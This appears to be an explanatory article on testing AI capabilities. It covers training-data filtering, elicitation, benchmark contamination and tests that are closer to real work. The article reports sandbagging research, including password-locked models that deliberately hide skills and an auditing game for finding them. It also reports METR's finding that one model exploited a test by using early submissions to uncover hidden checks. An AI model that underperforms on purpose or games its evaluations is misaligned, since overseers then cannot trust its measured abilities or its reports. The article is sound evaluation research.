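Most of these experiments removed specialised knowledge from the training data. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as which gene a particular drug affects, from grammar or arithmetic, and the fact usually appears in only a small part of the training data. Removing that part leaves the model with little from which to learn or infer it. The strong and weak forms of the claim about training data both predict this result, so successfully filtering out facts doesn't show which form is correct.

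O'Brien and colleagues contrast facts with tendencies such as using toxic language. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive without having read the removed examples because abuse takes no precise knowledge, but they did not test this hypothesis directly.

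Hacking is harder to prevent by leaving out data, for a related reason. Looking for a flaw in a program involves many of the same steps whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Either way, one has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might fail, run it and interpret the result. A model can practise all of this on ordinary programming tasks.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, is a large-scale example. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's offensive hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did this by removing cyberattack material from training, which lowered the score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

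Despite the removal, the score rose by 48 points from one model to the next, which is 83% of the 57.5 points it would have risen otherwise. The removal looks more effective when measured by failures, which it doubled from 9.5% to 19%. By either measure, most of the improvement did not depend on the material that Moonshot took out.

This was probably not a test of pretraining filters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. If Moonshot removed the cyberattack material only from this later stage, K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Reinforcement learning often makes existing skills more reliable, and practice on other tasks could have done this for hacking. The result would count against the strong claim only if very few demonstrations of hacking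 remained anywhere in the training data.

General programming ability did not automatically make Moonshot's Kimi K3 good at hacking. It did well on general benchmarks but poorly on cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, which contain few examples of advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. This explanation rests on an unproven accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs. If the explanation is right, K3's training data had in effect been filtered by accident, and the resulting weakness had largely disappeared by the next model.

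The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new networks, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI treats Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as the frontier of closed models at that time. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of removing the material, because a version of K3.1 Pro trained with it might have done better. But it shows that the released model was still strong at hacking.

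Some skills can be withheld as thoroughly as facts. Shilov and colleagues removed most of their small model's ability to read Spanish, which was possible because English stories teach almost no Spanish. The vintage models could write only the simplest Python, because nothing written before 1931 was much of a substitute for code. How completely a skill can be withheld seems to depend on whether the remaining data can teach the same steps. A developer might have to remove most of the programming data to withhold hacking as completely as Python was withheld from the vintage models, and few customers would want the resulting model.

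Better filters may not solve this problem. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier selects text about a subject, while some of the text that most improves a capability may not mention the subject. They suggest that developers could instead measure how much each piece of text contributes to the capability and remove the most influential pieces. For hacking, those pieces might well include ordinary records of people finding and fixing bugs.

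## When a model fails a test, is the capability missing?

A failed test shows that a model did not do a task under that test's conditions. To argue that the model can't do it, testers have to rule out other causes by improving the prompt, allowing more attempts and time, supplying better tools and, finally, fine-tuning the model a little. Trying to get a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation. Experiments on models with deliberately hidden skills suggest that a few good training examples usually recover a skill that prompting fails to bring out. But the more training a model needs, the harder it is to tell whether the training revealed the skill or taught it.

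### Why a capable model can fail

Suppose a model scores zero on a test of Welsh translation. Its training data may have contained no Welsh, but there are several other possibilities:

- It can translate Welsh but does so correctly only once in a few hundred attempts.
- The prompt or the required answer format is unlike anything in its training.
- It refuses, perhaps because the text is a medical letter and post-training taught it to avoid medical questions.
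- It reaches a limit on time or text before it finishes.

An agent may also fail because it doesn't know the harness, as Peng and colleagues found. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself, would make it do so. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but couldn't include a whole dictionary. This definition makes it very hard to show that a capability is missing, because an untried prompt might bring it out.

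### What each step of elicitation can show

When a model fails a test, testers should first try the methods that give it the least help. If the model passes once the question is clearer, it already had the skill. If it passes only with tools or further training, some of the skill may have come from those.

| Step | If the model now succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer prompts and solved examples | It had the skill, unless the examples gave it away | Very little follows |
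| More attempts and more time | It has the skill but is unreliable or slow | Its success rate at this budget is probably below a known limit |
| Better tools or another harness | The model and tools together can do the task | The interface is probably not the main obstacle |
| Fine-tuning on a few correct examples | It probably had the skill, or the skill was easy to teach | It probably lacks the skill, if the examples were good |

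The limit in the second row comes from the pass@k formula. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives the highest success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with them:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 128 failed attempts at one problem, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 2.3%. After 10,000 failures, the limit is about 0.03%. These limits apply only to the prompt and budget used in the test.

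More attempts don't help if every attempt ends too early. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AISI tested agents with different limits on how many tokens they could use. About 8% of the tasks in one set of hacking exercises were solved only with a limit of 10 million tokens or more. A longer exercise would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million. The tokens an agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

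An agent's score is only a lower bound on its ability if the score is still rising when the agent runs out of tokens. Once the score has levelled off, more tokens probably won't help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

Tools can make a success harder to interpret. An agent that translates Welsh with an online dictionary may know the grammar but not the words, or it may know neither and copy a published translation. Testing the steps separately, as Qu did with primitives, can help show what the tool supplied.

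### Testing the methods on hidden skills

When a tester doesn't find a skill, they need to know whether their method would have found it if the model had it. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built password-locked models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. They trained each model to give a strong model's answers when the password was present and to imitate a much weaker model when it was absent. For example, a programming model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate the poor answers of one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with the password.

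| Hidden skill | Correct examples needed to recover most of it |
|---|---|
| Writing programs or solving mathematics problems | Often one |
| Explaining errors in code | Few, but performance stayed well below the level with the password |
| Answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | A few hundred |

A worked solution contains far more information than the letter of a correct option, which may explain why multiple-choice questions needed so many more examples. Training on some kinds of problem could also unlock others, even when different kinds had different passwords. Examples were much less effective when they came from subjects in which the researchers had not hidden the skill.

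The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often fell far short of their own hidden ability, however many examples they received. This is a problem when testing for skills beyond those of the people or models that write the examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried recovering skills through rewards alone. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated the process. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors if the model's visible answers were good enough to start with. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model had learned to imitate one that could solve very few of the problems, because it then produced few correct answers to reinforce.

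The lock may be shallow because these models learned the skill before the lock was added. To test this, the researchers trained small models from scratch, with the lock in place, to apply simple functions to short lists of digits. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, but the number was still small.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) repeated the test with larger models. One team hid skills in two models based on Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. It hid Cedar's skills on many tests and Oak's only on a set of hacking exercises. Another team looked for the hidden skills without knowing which models had them.

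Prompting was unreliable. The searchers tried solved examples and sixteen other system prompts, but Cedar improved less than some ordinary models. Training models to stop refusing also failed, because scores on most tests went down even though refusals fell almost to zero. A tester who stopped at either point would have wrongly concluded that the skills were missing.

Fine-tuning on a single correct example from the relevant test recovered all the hidden skills, although the team ran this check on Oak only after the game had ended. Examples from other tests also unlocked Cedar's hidden skills but had almost no effect on Oak's hacking. For instance, an example from a reasoning test raised Oak's score on that test by 7 percentage points but did not improve its hacking. Like the earlier results, this suggests that the examples should come from the task the model failed.

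The same training also raised the scores of ordinary models, including two that each gained 10 points on one test. Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the training did more than remove the lock. The method also kept whichever version of the model scored best on the test, which would tend to exaggerate the gains.

These experiments show that fine-tuning can find skills that prompting misses, but skills a model learned naturally may be harder to find. A locked model follows a fairly simple rule about when to perform well, and Greenblatt and colleagues had strengthened most of the skills before hiding them. A skill that a model picked up from a few scattered documents may be much less prominent. Fine-tuning on one example might not recover it, so a failure is weaker evidence that the skill is missing.

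### Did the training reveal the skill or teach it?

There is no fixed number of examples below which fine-tuning must have revealed a skill the model already had, rather than taught it a new one. Whether it did depends on how much the examples could have taught.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on ten pairs of Welsh and English sentences that contain 80 different Welsh words. It then correctly translates new sentences that contain hundreds of other Welsh words. The examples can't have taught the model those words, so it must have learned them earlier. The examples probably taught it that it should translate, and in what format.

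This argument is much weaker for skills that fit into a short rule. In one of Taylor and colleagues' tests, models played tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always played the same way. After training on one winning game, most of the models won nearly every time, because they could copy the moves.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much useful information a model absorbs from its fine-tuning examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on the correct answer. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

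excess description length = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

If the loss uses logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Suppose a model's loss is 6 bits on the first example, 2 bits on the second and 1 bit on each of the next 98, and its final loss on new examples is 1 bit. The total loss above that final level is 5 + 1, or 6 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily from 6 bits to 1 over 1,000 examples, the total is about 2,500 bits. The first pattern suggests that the model only had to recognise which of its existing skills to use, while the second suggests that it was learning something new.

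Donoway and colleagues checked this measure in two ways. When they shuffled the answers at random, the total fell almost to zero, so the measure doesn't just count training effort. When they taught a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand, the information it needed in later fine-tuning fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already had the skill, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach a large fraction of its best performance.

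The measure depends on the training method, and it doesn't distinguish a model that has understood a task from one that has found a shortcut. When a model learns the answer format, the loss also drops quickly at the start of training, which can look like training has revealed a skill the model already had. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the response that contains the answer.

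Another approach is to limit how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. At 32 bits per weight, 100 weights can hold at most 400 bytes, which is far too little for a Welsh vocabulary but could be enough for an answer format or a short rule.

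Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, focus on what the model could do before training. They say that training reveals a capability if it makes more reliable something the model could already produce within a practical budget, and creates one if it brings something new within reach. A large rise in the score doesn't settle which has happened. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the new model close to the original. The ideal result gives each response y the probability

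q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

p(y) is the original probability of response y, R(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for others, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^10, or about 22,000. A success rate of one in a thousand becomes about 96%, but one in a billion becomes about 0.002%. Training can therefore make a skill reliable even if most tests would have missed it, without adding anything new.

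Li and Liu's test is useful when a tester can sample the original model many times, but it can conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues' definition. A password-locked model has its hidden skill, but a tester without the password might never see it in any practical number of attempts. Finding no successes before fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the fine-tuning taught the skill.

Sometimes a model that fails a test has part of the capability. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studied how quickly fine-tuning taught a model to match medical terms with their identifiers, and found that the speed depended partly on what the pretrained model already knew. If the model already weakly associated a term with its identifier, fine-tuning may have strengthened that association instead of creating a new one. In such a case, reporting how much training the model needed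 is more informative than calling the skill present or absent.

### Controls that would separate the two

The most useful control is a second model known to lack the relevant data. Ideally, it would have the same design and training as the model under test, except that its developers removed the subject from its training text. The tester would fine-tune both models in the same way and compare their gains.

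Suppose sixteen examples raise the test model's score from 2% to 60%. If the control rises only from 2% to 5%, the examples probably revealed a skill the test model already had. If the control rises to 55%, they probably taught most of the skill. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous biology would make good controls, because they have counterparts trained on unfiltered data. A vintage model is a rougher control, because it differs from a modern model in many ways besides the missing subject.

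Even a good control can mislead, because removing a subject from the training data may also remove related skills that would have helped the model learn it. The control would then improve slowly partly because it lacks those skills. Testing how quickly both models learn a different new skill would show whether the control learns more slowly in general.

Testers can add three cheaper checks:

- They can fine-tune a copy on responses with the right format but wrong answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even examples from the weak model that their locked models imitated slightly raised scores on two of four tasks, so some gains don't come from correct answers.
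- They can hide a similar skill in another copy and confirm that their method recovers it. Without this check, a failure to find a skill may only mean that the method doesn't work.
- They can try to improve the model without supplying any answers from outside. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that this can match or beat training with human supervision on a range of tasks. A gain can't then come from copying outside answers, although the model may still learn something new from its own.

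If a skill appears after fine-tuning on a few examples, on problems those examples could not have taught, and a matched control model doesn't improve, it is reasonable to say that fine-tuning revealed the skill. If the skill takes thousands of examples to appear, that claim needs much stronger evidence. Outside testers can rarely run the best version of this comparison on a commercial model, because they would need an otherwise identical model trained without the subject and permission to fine-tune both.

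### How evaluators handle elicitation

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist AISI uses, tells researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, choose the type of analysis, and keep test material out of any training data. It also tells them to find and fix egregious failures, make sure the agent is using its tools properly, and try prompting methods that might help. Researchers also report attempts that didn't work, so colleagues don't repeat them. AISI matches the effort to the threat it is studying, since a skilled group with plenty of computing power can get more out of a model than a beginner.

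Token limits have become a larger part of this work. In earlier tests, many agents stopped improving early, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI and the security company Irregular found that this has been changing since November 2025, and that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports how the results change. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model complete harder tasks.

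The token budget can change the result a great deal. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long it would take a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, also publishes guidance on elicitation. METR (2024) includes this guidance in an example protocol for testing whether agents could cause harm by acting autonomously. METR's *autonomy evals guide* covers how to estimate capabilities when elicitation may have fallen short, and which checks to run on the results. It also warns that testers will overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss real failures as spurious. METR has separately outlined research on how large a safety margin to add for improvements developers might make after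 a test.

Testers can read the records of an agent's work to help decide which failures to dismiss. AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) describes an effort to do this with some of the thousands of records AISI's tests produce. An agent may score zero because a tool broke or because it planned badly, but only the bad plan gives testers much information about the model.

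Even with records of an attempt, testers sometimes can't tell how to count it. In a 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model sometimes exploited the test, for example by using early submissions to reveal hidden checks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle was 11.3 hours when such attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when METR left them out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. When an agent takes a shortcut, the attempt doesn't show whether it can do the task properly. To find out, testers would have to close the loophole and run the task again.

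## When an agent passes a test, will it do as well in real work?

Often it won't. An agent's training may have prepared it for the test better than for the job, and the test may check only part of what the job requires. The gap between test performance and job performance varies widely between tests, so a score is most useful when the test's tasks come from the work the agent will do.

### Three ways to raise a score

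Suppose a benchmark contains 500 bookkeeping problems. A model's training could raise its score in several ways:

- The training data could include the problems themselves, or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination.
- The model could practise on thousands of other bookkeeping problems in the same format.
- The developer could build a simulated office with the same software, requests and scoring rules as the benchmark, and use reinforcement learning to train an agent there.

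Memorised answers are useless for next month's accounts, while practice on similar problems can make a model better at bookkeeping. But in all three cases the score may rise more than the model's general bookkeeping ability, and someone who sees only the score can't tell how much more.

### Copies that filters miss

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for long strings of text that also appear in the test. This misses reworded problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one test item asks for a function that turns a list of lists into a single list. Olmo 3's training data contained a function that did the same job with different code.

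The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of about 76% of the programming competition problems in CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic in the reinforcement learning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

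To measure the effect of such duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in a benchmark. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves, and on a related benchmark:

| Benchmark | Before | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (mystery stories) | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% → 29.3% |
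| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |

On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved just as much on questions it had not practised, so it must have learned something about this kind of mystery and not only the answers. The improvement did not carry over to another set of detective puzzles, where random guessing scores about 24%, but those puzzles may have been too hard for the model to show any progress.

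The MBPP result looks more like ordinary learning, because the related Python test improved even more than MBPP did. Flattening a list is also a common task, so any large collection of code will contain examples of it. A high MBPP score can therefore be a fair measure of skill at common exercises but a poor guide to skill at unusual ones.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic amount of contamination. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, and added rewritten MuSR questions to ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. Three models trained on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of MuSR they had not practised than the same models trained on clean data. Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR questions, so this experiment estimates the effect if such duplicates were as common as those of MBPP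 questions.

### Practice on the type of task

A model can also practise a type of test without seeing its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025; first released in 2024) compared 56 base models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. It grouped the models by whether they were trained before or after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining.

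Newer models might do better just because developers had spent more computation on them. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

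To correct for this, they gave all 56 models the same practice before comparing them, fine-tuning them on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models gained much more from this than newer ones, and the newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The newer models had apparently already had most of this practice.

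Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only some copies of the older models gave those copies an advantage of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and training all the copies the same way removed it. The second used two tests on which newer models had no clear advantage. These tests normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. When the researchers listed the answers as multiple-choice options instead, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in the original format too.

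The correction is useful for finding out which developer's pretraining works best. It is less useful for choosing a product, because customers use a model as released and often can't fine-tune it. A company that can fine-tune could adapt the method by training each candidate model on the same examples of the company's own work.

### Practice environments that resemble benchmarks

Many benchmarks consist of tasks and a program that scores the results. Reinforcement learning needs the same two things, so a developer can easily build training tasks that look like a benchmark.

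Some developers check such tasks for copies of test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near copies and tasks with the same meaning. But practice tasks can pass this check and still closely resemble a benchmark in their tools, length and scoring.

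An agent that has prepared for one benchmark should do worse when a new version comes out. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
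| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |

SWE-2 had the highest score on the older version but less than half of GPT-6 Astra's score on the newer one. Developers had more time to prepare for the older version, which may explain some of this. The older version may also have become too easy to show differences between these models. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning, which added 4.5 points on the older version and 5.8 on the newer one, so the benefit of that round of training was not limited to the more familiar test.

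### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 Python repair problems from earlier sections, was the usual test for coding agents. Each problem is a bug that the developers of a public project have already fixed, and hidden tests check the agent's repair. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains its reasons.

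One reason was that the tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the task is to make a program read the type labels in Python code. The hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

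The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the problems for up to 15 turns each, and all three reproduced details of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash quoted the official fix for one problem when given only its ID number.

Memorizing the official fix is especially useful when the tests are faulty, because the model can then supply the names the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled that the web framework Django had added an option called `edit_only` around version 4.1. The tests required that option, but the problem description did not specify it.

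OpenAI found about 82 of the 500 problems to be faulty, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%. If Vals AI used the same problems and tests, Opus 5 must have solved at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered the missing details or guessed them from each project's conventions, but we can't tell which from the score. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

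Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems contained errors. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI improved its harness and raised its token limits in February 2026, so part of the apparent progress on this test came from better testing.

### Tests closer to real work

Even a fair set of hidden tests checks only whether code works. The people who maintain a project also care whether they can read the code and whether it will cause trouble later. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents, without telling them who or what wrote each one.

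The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Even after METR divided the agents' approval rates by 68% to adjust for this, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected patches were untidy, while others broke something else or did not fix the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. They had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what they could do.

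FrontierCode builds this kind of review into the test. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and decided what would make them refuse a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution that has any of these faults scores zero, and the rest earn points for quality. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail because tests that pass there don't detect the bug.

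Agents can score much lower on FrontierCode than on older tests. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but 29.3% on FrontierCode. The FrontierCode score appears to cover only the 50 hardest tasks, so much of the gap comes from how Lu and colleagues chose them. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on those 50 tasks but 51.8% on the full set of 150.

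Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more projects. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5% on the new one, while the score of Cognition's SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. Unacceptable solutions score zero and acceptable ones score at most 100%, so the share of its solutions that met the maintainers' rules must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher.

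*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It gave agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

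Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on freelance projects but less than four points higher on FrontierCode 2.0. Someone who saw only the coding scores would not have expected such a large difference on the freelance projects.

Developers may have trained their agents on projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, and outsiders can't rule this out. That would matter less than training for a multiple-choice test, because the agents would be practicing work that people pay for. But if an agent does worse than a professional on more than half of such projects, someone needs to check its work.

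### Being right every time

Someone who relies on an agent every day also needs it to succeed consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with small changes between the questions in each group. Each model answered each question six times without tools.

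The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 answers in all. For one question with c correct answers out of n, the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all correct is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The group's score is the product of this figure across the four questions. One mistake lowers pass^4 much more than it lowers accuracy. A model that answers a question correctly in five of six attempts has an accuracy of 83% on that question, but a pass^4 of 5/15, or 33%.

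| Model | One answer | All 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly across questions, it would have given 16 correct answers about 70% of the time. It did much better because it got a few questions wrong almost every time and the rest nearly always right.

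These figures understate how well the models would do on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People made mistakes too. When four people tried one question from each group, all four were right on 63% of the questions, even though the researchers had already removed those that two or more people missed. The five best models were right in all four attempts on 94% to 98% of questions. Four different people are not the same as one person answering four times, but the comparison suggests that the models' errors stand out mainly because people rarely make the same ones.

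The results don't by themselves show that gaps in training data caused the errors. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects, and the way a model processes images could cause that. A model that failed one question in a group usually answered the other three correctly every time, which would be hard to explain if it lacked a skill. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either overlooked a change and answered a familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise. Those errors look more like they came from common training examples, but Kelly and colleagues did not vary or examine any model's training data.

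### Do practice tasks explain uneven ability?

Some researchers think models' abilities are uneven largely because of what developers choose to train them on. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that companies take ideas for reinforcement learning tasks from the benchmarks they want to do well on. If models also generalise poorly, this would explain why they score well on benchmarks but disappoint in use. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, argued in a review of 2025 that laboratories build training environments similar to benchmarks, so models improve much more on tasks like those in the benchmarks than on others.

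*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Such a gap could arise if developers train models more on checkable tasks, since reinforcement learning is easiest when software can score the result.

Against this view, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. We would expect much less agreement if each skill depended only on its own practice tasks and developers chose those tasks independently.

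Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single measure of general ability accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. A second, much weaker pattern distinguishes models that are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of the models that showed this pattern strongly were versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents.

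The article describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers with enough money work on all of them at once. The correlations also depend on which models Epoch AI compares. A model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test, so the correlations are higher than they would be among models released in the same month.

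An unusual test that developers had not prepared for could help to separate the two explanations, but Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model when its training data are secret. Coding in the esoteric programming languages described earlier is a plausible candidate. Agents with similar scores on ordinary coding differed greatly in these languages, which fits the contingent view, though narrow practice alone can't easily explain the strongest agent's success.

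General ability and practice on chosen tasks probably both matter. High scores on several benchmarks are a good reason to try an agent. The more a job differs from those benchmarks, the more important it is to test the agent on the job itself.

### Testing an agent for a particular job

Suppose a company wants an agent to answer customer requests. It should draw test tasks at random from its own records, because staff who pick examples by hand tend to choose clear or interesting ones. The mix affects the result as much as the agent does:

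| Request | Share of real requests | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 70% | 98% |
| Refund | 25% | 80% |
| Disputed charge | 5% | 30% |

A test with equal numbers of each request would give a score of 69%. Weighted by how often each request occurs, the score is

0.70 × 98% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.05 × 30% = 90.1%

The company also needs the separate figures, because one mishandled dispute may cost more than many failed password resets. A random sample of 200 requests would contain about ten disputes, too few for a reliable estimate. The company could test extra disputes and still give them a weight of 5% in the overall score.

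The people who normally do the work should decide what counts as success. They should also grade some of their colleagues' work without knowing who or what produced it, as METR's maintainers did. If they approve only 70% of their colleagues' work, an agent that scores 65% is close to the company's usual standard.

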